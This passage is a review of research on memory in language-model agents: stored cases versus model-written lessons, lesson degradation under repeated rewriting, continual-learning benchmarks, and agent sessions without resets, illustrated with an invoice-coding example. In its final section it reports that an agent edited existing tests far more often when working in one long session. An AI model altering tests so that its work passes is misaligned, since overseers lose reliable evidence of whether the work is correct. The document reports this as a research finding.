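Sarukkai and colleagues ran five copies of the agent and kept only the best-scoring success for each practice task. This raised the success rate on the puzzle game from 64 to 72 per cent. On ALFWorld, it made almost no difference by itself. The rate there reached 93 per cent when they also replaced the worst of the five stores with a copy of the best after 10 practice tasks, then after 20, 40 and so on. Stores built from the worst-scoring successes did worse on both tests, so success on a task is only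 a rough guide to whether the record of it will help with the next.

### Results with newer models

Xiong and colleagues got their main results from a model that is now well out of date. They repeated part of the driving experiment with two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and found the same advantage for cases that match the answer key. These repeats did not include an agent that stored everything, so they don't show whether an unfiltered store harms stronger models' performance as much.

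A later paper, *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025), tested agents that stored failed attempts as well as successful ones, each labelled with its outcome. On ALFWorld, an agent using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 25 per cent of tasks with the mixed store, compared with 59 per cent in the main experiment and 24 per cent for an agent that retrieved no past cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected on the same test, with 76 per cent against 74. But on ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, Claude's rate fell from 46 to 27 per cent, while Gemini's hardly changed. So whether stored failures harm a model's performance may depend on the kind of task.

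Wei and colleagues also built an agent that could review its retrieved cases and discard unhelpful ones while it worked. With Claude, it succeeded in 92 per cent of ALFWorld tasks whether or not the store included failures, but with Gemini its success rate still fell by nine points when failures were included. The agent gained most from memory on tests whose tasks closely resembled one another, which is encouraging for work as repetitive as coding invoices.

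Wang and colleagues report more favourable results from storing everything. They let agents practise for ten rounds, saving each attempt and its outcome, and then tested them on new tasks without updating the store. They used three recent open-weight models and three tests (ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and an online shopping simulation). Agents that retrieved the saved cases beat agents with no memory in all nine combinations, with an average success rate of 53.5 per cent against about 41 per cent. On ALFWorld, for instance, the success rate of Google's Gemma 4 rose from 72.7 to 96.0 per cent.

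This contradicts the earlier findings less than it appears to, because the records included accurate outcomes from the simulation itself, whereas the unfiltered stores in Xiong and colleagues' experiment contained only the tasks and what the agent had done. The comparison here was also with no memory at all, rather than with a store of successes. In *StreamBench*, too, a full store with accurate verdicts usually beat an empty one but did worse than a store of right answers. An agent that saves unreviewed invoices has no accurate verdicts to save with them.

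Newer agents can still follow precedents too readily. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) tested coding agents with five kinds of memory on the histories of real software projects. On 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory, the researchers found 115 failed attempts in which memory had visibly shaped the mistake. Agents applied an old solution to the wrong component, made larger changes than the task required, or kept using an old approach after tests had shown it was wrong. Because the researchers chose tasks the agent could already do, memory could do little to improve the results, so these failures show how memory can cause mistakes but not whether it made the agents worse overall.

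### Simulated reviewers and clear answers

Xiong and colleagues got their best results when they used the answer key to simulate a reviewer. The same key graded the agents, so this reviewer never approved an answer that would be graded as wrong. A real reviewer misses some errors and may misunderstand the policy, so a company should expect less improvement than in these experiments. The difference depends on how well its reviewers tell right actions from wrong ones, since the same storage and deletion rules helped with one judge and did harm with another.

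Most of the tasks also have clear answers that a program can check immediately. A household simulation, for example, reports whether the agent put the cup in the cupboard. Invoice coding gives no such signal. By the time an auditor finds a wrong record, the agent may have copied the error into dozens of others, and a rule that applies only to new cases would never lead it to revisit them.

The runs were also short. The longest in Xiong and colleagues' study had 2,392 tasks, and their tables give one score per rule, with no margin of error. The choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain differences as large as those on health records. But Sarukkai and colleagues' repeated runs diverged because of what each agent happened to save first, and a single run can't show the size of that effect.

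Xiong and colleagues tested one change in working conditions, an abrupt shift in the kind of task. They sorted the health-records and driving tasks into three groups and gave the agents one group at a time. Agents that used the answer key to select their cases generally performed about as well as they had when the tasks were mixed. However, the right answer to each task stayed the same, so old records could become less relevant but not incorrect.

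## Experiments on agents that turn past cases into lessons

Many agents store lessons that a model has written from past cases, instead of the cases themselves. The model can write an inaccurate lesson even when the record of the case is accurate.

### Bad lessons from correct solutions

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, starting from cases they knew to be useful. Either the model had already solved the tasks in them, or the researchers supplied the correct solutions. A model then wrote lessons from the cases and revised those lessons as more cases arrived.

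One test took place in WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. GPT-5.4-mini used Agent Workflow Memory, a method that turns past cases into reusable step-by-step procedures. With procedures drawn from 8 examples, it completed 64 per cent of 50 new shopping tasks. With procedures drawn from 128 examples, it completed 20 per cent, the same as with no memory. When the agent read the original cases instead, adding examples did not cause such a drop. At least one procedure led the agent to keep clicking through pages of search results when it should have bought something, and removing that procedure raised the success rate.

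The same rise and fall appeared in ScienceWorld, the simulation of school science experiments. The model updated its lessons after every four cases. Its score peaked around step 20 and then declined until step 100, regardless of the limit on memory size. In some versions, it ended below its score without memory.

The clearest result comes from 19 visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI type, in which the solver has to work out from a few examples how one grid of coloured squares becomes another. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without memory. It then went through the same puzzles repeatedly, updating its lessons after each one with the correct solution available. By the tenth round its accuracy on these puzzles was 52.6 per cent, or about ten of the 19. (The paper's abstract gives 54 per cent as the share that GPT-5.4 failed, but the results show that this was roughly the share it still solved.)

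Luck can't explain this drop. Some decline is expected when researchers choose puzzles that a model has just solved, because a few of those successes will have been lucky. But GPT-5.4 stayed at 100 per cent on the same 19 puzzles when it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in a single pass.

Zhang and colleagues also made ten complete runs on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least some of the time without memory. Its average accuracy was 58.5 per cent without memory, 55.1 per cent after one round of updates and 38.5 per cent after ten. The first round hardly changed the average, but the model now failed 11 puzzles in all ten runs, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83 per cent of the time. The lessons may have committed it to particular approaches, which made it more reliable on some puzzles and unable to solve others.

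### One pass or many

In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, agents did 17 to 38 percentage points worse when a model had updated their lessons batch by batch than when it had written them all at once. Since both sets of lessons came from the same cases, the repeated updating must have caused the drop.

A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose a rule tells the agent to code Northgate's parcel deliveries to postage, and that whenever the model rewrites its rules there is a 3 per cent chance that it drops the word "parcel". After one pass, the word has a 97 per cent chance of surviving. After 100 rewrites the chance is

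$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$$

A model that has only the rules to work from cannot notice the loss, so it has no reason to put the word back.

Starting with good lessons doesn't prevent the decline. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write a strong set for ALFWorld, then had the smaller GPT-5-nano continue updating it from the same pool of cases. Three other models that used the lessons all did worse as the updates went on. This may be partly because GPT-5-nano is a weaker model, though it had no new cases to misinterpret.

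To see which part of the updating causes the harm, the researchers had GPT-5.4 go through the same puzzles in the same order under different restrictions.

| What the model does at each update | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrites its existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only adds lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Only adds lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
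| Keeps the original cases and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

In these figures, banning rewriting adds only 7 points and also hiding the old lessons adds another 20, although Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step. A model that can see its earlier lessons apparently repeats their mistakes in the new ones. Even the best version with lessons scores almost 7 points below using the original cases, because the first summary leaves out something useful.

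### How a model misreads correct cases

One cause of bad lessons is grouping different kinds of cases together. The puzzles in this test came in six types, and a model that was free to choose what to keep took 71 steps and 568 examples to store examples of all six. A model that had to write lessons after every eight examples didn't have that long, and it often merged different types of puzzle into one lesson. Lessons also got worse faster when batches mixed several kinds of task. A bookkeeping agent could make the same mistake with bills for sending parcels to customers and bills for bringing in stock, which look alike but belong in different accounts.

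Lessons can also lose the conditions under which they hold, as the Northgate rule did. In ALFWorld, lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere misled agents that had to clean the object first. Zhang and colleagues then compared one shared set of lessons with separate sets for each task, using a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks. A language model labelled the lessons, and by its labels the shared set gathered overgeneral lessons at about five times the rate of the separate sets and worthless ones at about 20 times the rate.

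The opposite problem arises when the cases are too similar. After repeated updates on a single family of puzzles, the model could still solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations, because its lessons described the examples it had seen instead of the method for solving them. A company that gets most of its invoices from a few suppliers would run the same risk.

### Stronger models also decline

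Zhang and colleagues gave four recent models the most favourable conditions they could arrange. Each model ran inside a general-purpose coding agent at maximum reasoning effort and could freely read, revise and delete its own notes.

| Model | No memory | Highest score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
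| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then got worse. Sonnet 5 still finished 8 points above its score without memory, GLM 5.2 finished where it started, and the other two finished 10 points below where they started.

Every score is an even number, which is consistent with a test of 50 puzzles. If the test was that size, ten points is only five puzzles. Some of each fall is also to be expected, because the highest of several scores is usually partly due to luck. The two 22-point falls are harder to explain by luck.

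The length of the notes does not seem to be the problem either, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points. An automatic search for better instructions recovered part of the loss, but the instructions it found worked by telling the model to distrust its memory.

### Rules that come back after deletion

Most of these tests used correct cases, but a deployed agent produces its own cases, and its rules influence them. It can therefore relearn a deleted rule from the cases it stored while following that rule. Wang and colleagues call this danger *error reproduction*. If an accountant deletes the rule "code Northgate to postage" but leaves the miscoded trade-fair deliveries among the agent's stored cases, the agent may infer the rule again with more apparent support than before, because the errors the rule caused count as evidence for it.

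Wang and colleagues found that an agent's earlier lessons were associated with its later ones, as we would expect if agents reproduce their errors. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because two lessons can also resemble each other if they come from the same kind of task.

Their remedy, which they call Anti-Persistence, is to keep the cases and their outcomes but throw each lesson away after one use. For every new task the agent retrieves similar cases. It can read them as they are, or have a model write temporary guidance from them: a pattern of actions to imitate, a higher-level plan, or a warning drawn from failures. Choosing among these four options is a bandit problem, like choosing whether to chase a supplier by email or telephone. The agent takes the option with the highest value of

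$$\hat{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the option's average reward on similar past tasks, weighted towards recent and closely related ones, with a penalty for any extra call to the model. $N$ is the number of past results the agent consults, and $n$ is the number of those that used this option. The second term favours options the agent has seldom tried, so that a few early failures don't permanently rule out an option. The constant $c$ sets how strongly it favours them.

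Wang and colleagues included this design in their ten-round practice experiment. Averaging its three tests gives these success rates:

| What the agent stores | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.0% | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| Lessons | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% |
| Whole cases | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% |
| Both | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% |
| Whole cases, with temporary lessons | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% |

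Every model scored higher on every test with stored lessons than with an empty memory. Whole cases usually worked better than stored lessons, and temporary lessons written from those cases worked better still, while using the fewest model calls on average of the memory designs tested. Adding stored lessons to whole cases lowered the weakest model's score by 10 points and raised the strongest model's by about 2. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that discarding the temporary lessons doesn't remove errors from the cases, so a wrong record can still mislead the agent.

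The models differed more with ExpeL, an earlier method that writes general rules from past attempts. On ALFWorld, ExpeL cut Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 29.3 to 7.2 per cent, but raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 70.4 to 88.0 per cent and Gemma 4's from 72.7 to 96.7 per cent. It is unclear from these figures whether Llama-4-Scout wrote worse rules or was worse at applying them.

### Methods that avoid wholesale rewriting

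Developers of agents that store lessons have run into the same problems and tried to prevent them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), which introduced a method called ACE, describes an agent that kept its notes in a single document and rewrote all of it at every update. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step, the agent cut the notes to 122 tokens and its accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it achieved without notes.

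ACE keeps a list of separate entries instead. One model attempts the task, a second examines the attempt for lessons, and a third proposes short additions. Ordinary software merges these into the list, so no model summarises everything at once. The reported average gains are 10.6 per cent on agent tasks and 8.6 per cent on tasks involving financial documents. But the method needs a reliable sign of whether each attempt worked. Without one, misleading advice could build up in the list and lower the score.

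ReMe, the system in *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025), focuses on which lessons to keep. It draws lessons from successes, from failures and from comparisons between the two, then removes those that prove unhelpful. With ReMe, the language model Qwen3-8B outperformed the larger Qwen3-14B without memory. This is good evidence that lessons can be better than no memory, but it doesn't show that they are better than the original cases.

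### Testing a rule before storing it

A model can also check a lesson before writing it down. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes experiments on this with the company's Claude models. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, recounts them in detail.

In a task from Continual Learning Bench, Claude answered a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer, it saw the correct one and could write notes for later questions. Each question started a new session, so only the notes carried over. Sonnet 4.6, an older model, left scattered files of untested guesses about what had gone wrong. Opus 4.7 marked which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to complete the process, and most of its entries stated a rule and how it knew the rule was right.

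The latest models did much better with notes. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the same work, reports that average scores rose from 0.655 without notes to 0.838 with them for Opus 5.5, and from 0.644 to 0.833 for Sonnet 5.5. These models had correct answers to test their rules against, which an agent coding unreviewed invoices would not have.

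Instructions also affected how much the notes helped. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of having notes when Anthropic told them to record only failures. Sonnet 4.6 nearly doubled its score when told to read its notes before answering and to test its explanations for past errors. Without those instructions, it read its notes first less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times in ten.

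Newer models are also more selective about what they record. After about 10,000 steps of the game Pokémon Red, Sonnet 3.7 had won one badge and written 413 files about individual battles, items and characters, many of which were soon out of date. Fable 5 had won four badges and had about ten files of plans and tested rules. Lorica (2026) concludes in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* that agents should store what is hard to rediscover, such as verified fixes. The advice is sensible, but Fable 5 is a much stronger model, so the difference in badges can't be credited to its notes alone.

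A model can still record something false, so Anthropic has Claude reread its logs between sessions, a process the company calls *dreaming*. In the game, Claude had noted that a landmark was on the east side of a mountain when it was on the west. With this note in memory, Claude fell back to the earlier part of the route three times and never reached the next city. When Anthropic then ran the review on the same notes, Claude checked them against the logs, corrected the mistake and went on to cross the mountain. This is a single incident, but it illustrates a kind of repair that an agent can't make once it has discarded its original records.

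### Searching the logs instead

An agent that keeps its logs to check its lessons might do as well by reading the logs instead of the lessons. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on ALFWorld and on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, by putting either all the past cases or all the lessons into the model's prompt.

| Test and model | No memory | All cases | ACE | Agent Workflow Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
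| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 90% | 79% | 65% |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini | 52% | 81% | 60% | 48% |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 92% | 73% | 81% |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 52% | 59% | 52% | 52% |
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 73% | 65% | 68% |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 66% | 74% | 68% |

Whole cases scored higher in five of the six rows. In the sixth, ACE beat every version of case memory tested, the best of which scored 70 per cent. A version of ACE that had the correct solutions also scored highest with Qwen3.5-27B on AppWorld, at 76 per cent.

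Condensing a history can delete facts. In *Raw RAG beat our memory system on fact recall*, Alfred and Bob (2026) compared their company's memory system, which turns documents into a graph of facts, with an ordinary search of the same 204 documents. They used 40 questions, each about one specific detail such as the name of a tool. The top five search results contained the answer 97.5 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for the memory system. Of the 16 answers missing from the memory system's top five, 11 were also missing from the rest of what it returned, typically about 97 entries. The test favours exact text because every question is about an exact detail. The documents were also themselves summaries of work sessions, so some information had presumably been lost before the test began.

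Kumar (2026), writing for the software vendor Hatchery, claims more broadly in *The bitter lesson for agent memory* that an agent that can search its own event log and query it like a database matches or beats specialised memory systems on all the major memory benchmarks. With strong models, dreaming added nothing to what the agent could get from the logs. Kumar's explanation is that anyone who writes a summary has to guess what future tasks will need, whereas an agent searching its logs already knows the task. Wang and colleagues' temporary lessons rest on the same reasoning.

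Anthropic's results agree with this in part. In another experiment, Opus 5 spent up to 128 sessions turning about 350,000 files from a software company into a set of linked pages, checking its statements against the files as it went. It then answered 25 questions. It met at most 48 per cent of the marking criteria using only the pages, 53 per cent using only a search of the original files, and 61 per cent using both, which also took about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. The pages were therefore more useful alongside the files than in place of them. However, Park notes that they brought no clear gain on a task where finding one document was usually enough. The experiment also used a company's documents rather than a history of the agent's own decisions.

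In *Agentics*, theahura (2026), whose company had built a product around stored transcripts of coding sessions, found that letting agents search those transcripts did not improve their performance on software tasks, provided they had other sources of context. A likely reason is that the finished code already contains most of what the next task requires.

Accurate lessons also don't help if the agent disregards them. The agents that Zhao and colleagues tested often ignored or misread condensed lessons, even when they had no other record of the past. The researchers attributed this partly to lessons that lacked usable content and partly to tasks that the model could already do from general knowledge. Training may help. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), from another vendor, describes using reinforcement learning to teach models which of their notes to read and when to go back to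 the primary sources. With a fixed set of high-quality notes, this raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the lessons were compared with. ReMe and Anthropic's database experiment compared them with an empty memory, while Kumar compared them with searchable logs. Wang and colleagues made both kinds of comparison, and their lessons beat an empty memory on every test but usually did worse than whole cases.

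In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, lessons often helped at first and did harm later, so a short test could measure only the gain. A company could avoid many rewrites of its invoice-coding rules by having a model draw them up once a quarter from all the approved invoices, instead of revising them after every invoice.

The strength of the model explains some of the difference, but GPT-5.5 also got worse while managing its own notes. Access to correct answers can't fully explain it either, because GPT-5.4 had them and still began failing puzzles it could solve before. Anthropic's models may have benefited because all their questions were about a database, so a rule that worked for one question had a good chance of applying to the next. The puzzles came in different types that a model could confuse.

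Agents often ignore lessons, yet lessons can do a lot of harm. These findings could both be true if agents ignore vague advice but follow specific instructions, such as the WebShop procedure that kept sending the agent to the next page.

What the agent keeps alongside its lessons probably matters most. When Zhang and colleagues let a model choose whether to store puzzles whole or condense them, it mostly stored them whole and was twice as accurate as a model forced to condense everything. Preventing it from writing any lessons did no harm. The researchers still don't consider storing whole cases a permanent solution, because the store grows without limit and a new task may need something that no single case contains. They recommend that agents write lessons selectively, wait until they have enough cases, and keep the cases that each lesson came from. For Northgate, this would mean waiting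 to write a rule until the store held correctly coded trade-fair deliveries as well as parcels, then attaching examples of both.

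## Tests of improvement over long streams of tasks

Researchers call an agent's improvement from one task to the next while it is in use *continual learning*. Several benchmarks published in 2026 test for it by giving an agent dozens or hundreds of tasks in order. Ordinary benchmark questions are of little use for this, even if the agent keeps its memory between them. A talk published by Snorkel AI, which helped build Continual Learning Bench, gives the example of a mathematics exam, where solving the first problem hardly helps with the second because the two have nothing in common. A test of learning needs tasks that share something the agent can discover and didn't already know from its training.

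Comparing early scores with late ones can still mislead. In Continual-ARC, Lenton and colleagues ran an agent with no memory, and it used more of its budget on kinds of puzzle it had seen before than on new kinds. The difference was 3 to 16 per cent of its budget, depending on the model. Since this agent couldn't learn or forget, the later puzzles must have been harder for it. A reset baseline avoids this problem.

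### Puzzles that return

Continual-ARC's main stream has 200 ARC-AGI puzzles of 25 types, each with its own rule for changing a grid. Every type appears eight times, in short bursts separated by gaps of up to 141 puzzles. The grid is new each time, so an agent can't reuse an old answer and has to remember the rule, or at least the examples that revealed it.

For each puzzle, the agent sees the grid and a label for the puzzle type. It loses one point for each worked example and each wrong attempt, with a limit of eight of each, and loses all 16 points if it fails. After each attempt, it learns only whether the answer was right.

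Suppose the wiped agent pays 4 points every time it meets a certain type, for three examples and one wrong answer. Over eight meetings it pays 32. Perfect memory would pay 4 the first time and nothing afterwards, so memory can save at most 28 points. If the agent that keeps its history pays 4 points and then 2 on each of the seven returns, its total is 18, and the share learned is

$$L = \frac{32-18}{32-4} = 0.5$$

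If bad notes made it pay 5 points on each return, its total would be 39 and the share learned would be −0.25.

After the stream, Lenton and colleagues freeze what the agent has learned and give it two tests of 100 puzzles. One test has new grids of the 25 familiar types. The other has types the agent has never seen, so it shows whether the agent has become better at solving puzzles in general. For both tests, they report how much less the agent cost than the wiped agent, as a share of the wiped agent's total cost.

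### Agents that keep notes and don't use them

Most of the runs used two fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.3 Flash, inside prime-agent, a program that gives a model tools and a place to keep notes. Every puzzle began a new conversation, and only what the agent had saved carried over. Lenton and colleagues compared the agent's notes with a cache that stored every purchased example and showed it again for free. They also built a program library, for which the model had to write each rule as a computer program. The library saved the program if it reproduced the examples, and ran it when that type of puzzle returned. The figures in parentheses are 95 per cent intervals.

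| Model and what it keeps | Share learned on the stream | Saved on familiar types | Saved on new types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, its own notes | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.03) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |
| Qwen, cached examples | 0.31 (0.19 to 0.45) | 0.37 (0.26 to 0.51) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |
| Qwen, notes with instructions to save programs | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.13) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |
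| Qwen, program library | 0.43 (0.25 to 0.64) | 0.65 (0.46 to 0.86) | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.09) |
| Qwen, weight updates | 0.43 (0.33 to 0.54) | 0.57 (0.48 to 0.67) | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.35) |
| GLM, its own notes | 0.12 (−0.16 to 0.36) | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.27) | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.10) |
| GLM, cached examples | 0.41 (0.29 to 0.53) | 0.44 (0.34 to 0.57) | −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.06) |
| GLM, notes with instructions to save programs | 0.62 (0.49 to 0.75) | 0.74 (0.64 to 0.84) | 0.07 (−0.02 to 0.16) |
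| GLM, program library | 0.68 (0.49 to 0.87) | 0.81 (0.59 to 1.00) | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.14) |

The agents saved less when they chose what to write down than the cache did, but GLM's notes still helped a little. Lenton and colleagues repeated the GLM run twice from scratch and pooled all three runs. The saving was 0.25 (0.17 to 0.33) on familiar task types and 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12) on new ones.

GLM had written down a rule for every type, but prime-agent showed it only six notes at the start of each puzzle and selected them without information about the puzzle's type. Types for which GLM had already written a note came up again 154 times, but the right note was among the six only 40 times. GLM used 10.6 per cent of its budget on those 40 puzzles and 23.7 per cent on the other 114. Invoice software that selected its notes before reading the supplier's name would leave out relevant rules in the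 same way.

GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, showed no measurable learning in any of three agent programs with only their default instructions. In prime-agent, notes carry over to later sessions only if the model marks them as global, and GPT-6 Luna never did this in 600 sessions. In hermes-agent, it loaded its saved skills on nearly every return, but they contained general advice that didn't reduce its costs. The third program, openclaw, never moved anything into the file that every later session reads.

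Lenton and colleagues then told GPT-6 Luna after every verdict to store anything that might help with later puzzles of the same type. With the model at its high reasoning setting, this instruction saved 0.42 (0.29 to 0.55) on familiar types in prime-agent, but nothing measurable in hermes-agent (−0.01 to 0.39) or openclaw (−0.02 to 0.17). In openclaw, the model wrote dozens of notes but read a note named for the puzzle only once in 329 logged returns.

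Much more specific instructions worked in all three programs. They told GPT-6 Luna to write one program for each type of task, check it against the examples, save it in a named folder and look there first when that type came up again. The saving rose to between 0.62 and 0.72. The same instructions helped GLM but not Qwen, the weakest of the three models.

Some of prime-agent's add-ons failed to load during these runs, which might have made its notes look worse than they are. When Lenton and colleagues replayed several hundred puzzles with the add-ons working, costs changed no more than chance would explain.

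### Getting better at new puzzles

Weight updates brought the only large saving on puzzle types the agent had never seen. Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen with DAgger, a method in which an expert, here GLM, labels the situations the learner reaches. The trained model solved between 47 and 52 of the 100 new puzzles, compared with 13 to 26 for the untrained model. Part of the gain came from learning to operate prime-agent, which the untrained Qwen did badly. But the untrained Qwen solved only 31 in a plain question-and-answer loop without prime-agent, so the training seems to have improved its puzzle-solving too.

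GLM's notes didn't have this effect. In one experiment, GLM played the whole stream, and Qwen then received everything GLM had stored, about 89,000 tokens, in every prompt. Qwen saved 0.64 on familiar puzzle types, about as much as after training, but only 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) on new ones. It could apply GLM's stored programs to the puzzles they were written for but couldn't get anything more general from them.

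These results are less informative about an agent that learns only from its own history, because the training data came from a stronger model. When Lenton and colleagues instead trained Qwen on the outcomes of its own attempts, progress stalled after a few early wins. The successful training was also expensive, costing about $1,250 for computing and GLM's labels over a stream of 200 puzzles, or roughly $6 a puzzle.

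More users gave the system more varied training data. When two users each brought 25 types of their own, the saving on new types rose from 0.29 to 0.40. With four users, the saving was at first no higher (0.39). But it rose to 0.46 when Lenton and colleagues retrained the model from the start on all four users' data, so the extra data was useful, but not under the original training schedule.

### Hidden rules in more realistic work

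Puzzles make learning easy to measure, but they differ greatly from office work. *Continual Learning Bench* has six tasks, each checked for realism by two or three experts in the field. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the database is reorganised, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true. The other tasks include forecasting sales, playing poker and finding free radio channels.

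The benchmark divides the improvement over a reset baseline by the room there was to improve:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{history}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

An agent that scores 0.40 from a fresh start and 0.55 with its history, where the maximum is 1, has a gain of 25 per cent. This scale is harsher than the share learned in Continual-ARC, which doesn't require any saving the first time the agent meets a type. Here even a perfect learner would probably fall short of 100 per cent, because it has to use some of the early questions to find out how the database works.

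| How the agent keeps its history | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 20.1% (±9.1) | 25.4% (±3.6) |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves short memories | 20.2% (±5.9) | – |
| A notepad the model edits | 7.8% (±3.0) | 18.2% (±3.4) |
| ACE's list of lessons | 8.6% (±2.5) | – |
| The developer's own coding agent | 14.6% | 23.9% (±5.7) |

The researchers tested twelve combinations of model and method, and all of them did better on average with a history than without one. They conclude that keeping the whole history beats dedicated memory systems. That holds for ACE, which with GPT-5.4 gained less than half as much as keeping the whole history did, at more than three times the cost, but Mem0 gained just as much as keeping the whole history.

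Gains varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Sonnet 4.6 clearly learned to forecast sales and to find radio channels, but gained almost nothing from experience in poker, software engineering or a task on disease outbreaks, where correlations seem to have misled it. Agents often kept a wrong early belief even after being told that the answers based on it were wrong. Newer models may be better at this, since Anthropic's later experiments with the database task found large benefits from notes.

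Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, criticise earlier benchmarks for stringing tasks together with little analysis of how they relate. If an agent then fails to improve, it may have learned badly, or there may have been nothing useful to learn. They therefore control which tasks are related. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) says AgentCL's task streams cover coding, research and language reasoning, and test whether an agent can combine what it learned on different tasks. The agent goes through the tasks twice and is scored separately on how well it picks up new knowledge, keeps old knowledge and applies either to different tasks. In Lenton and colleagues' survey of benchmarks, AgentCL is one of the few that do not tell the agent whether it succeeded.

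### Practising a board game

Epoch AI, a research group, tests learning with *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known card-based board game. A model plays the opening section repeatedly, takes notes, and is told that only its last few games count. The section has 21 objectives, and an experienced human completed 20.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported no improvement over 30 games for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models did better than older ones, but only because they started at a higher level. The models kept making the same tactical mistakes and rarely experimented. The choice of starting cards can double the best possible score, yet the models mostly stayed with a few kinds of deck, even in games that didn't count. When the researchers gave them an experienced player's advice, they completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives,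 so part of the problem was that they hadn't worked out such advice themselves.

Epoch AI later added a better comparison, between runs of ten games and runs of only two. Each run's score is the better of its last two games, so a lucky game is equally likely to help either kind of run. The *learning score* is the difference between the ten-game and two-game scores.

By October, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page reported that newer models improved with more games. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten games than with two, while other leading models gained two or three. Earlier models' learning scores had been negative or indistinguishable from zero. Epoch AI associates the improvement with better notes. Playing 18 games instead of ten added little.

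High scores can still come from a much narrower skill than playing the whole game well. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October that GPT-6 Astra had scored perfectly in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned. The best human player had found the same trick. Using it is a legitimate way to win, but a player who relies on it doesn't need to learn to manage the rest of the game.

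### When nobody resets the session

Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026), in *No Reset*, tested whether an agent's history harms its work on tasks that don't require that history. They had agents do ordinary, separate tasks one after another in a single session, where conversation and files carried over. In GAIA2, the agent acts as a personal assistant on a simulated phone for up to 20 tasks in a row, and any mistake it makes in the calendar or contacts stays there. In SWE-Bench Pro, it fixes up to 40 problems in a software project, but starts each one from a clean copy of the code.

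Average success hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points. Consistency, the share of tasks an agent solves in all three runs, was lower without resets in eight of nine combinations of model and test. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest scores 50 per cent on both measures. An agent with an even chance of solving each task in each run also averages 50 per cent, but solves only about 12.5 per cent of tasks in all three. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4's average fell by 0.2 points, while its consistency fell by 7.6 points.

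The agents also did less work, writing 20 to 60 per cent fewer tokens per task. Some of this was sensible reuse, since an agent that knows a project needn't read every file again, but agents also reused faulty shortcuts. One agent wrote a script that fetched only the first 130 contacts, and later tasks used it without checking whether there were more. Across 1,574 runs, agents succeeded 77.2 per cent of the time with scripts that had a fixed limit, and 86.7 per cent with scripts that checked they had everything. The comparison isn't controlled, because harder tasks may have led to worse scripts. DeepSeek v4 Pro edited existing tests 542 times when it did the software tasks in sequence, compared with 56 times when it did them separately.

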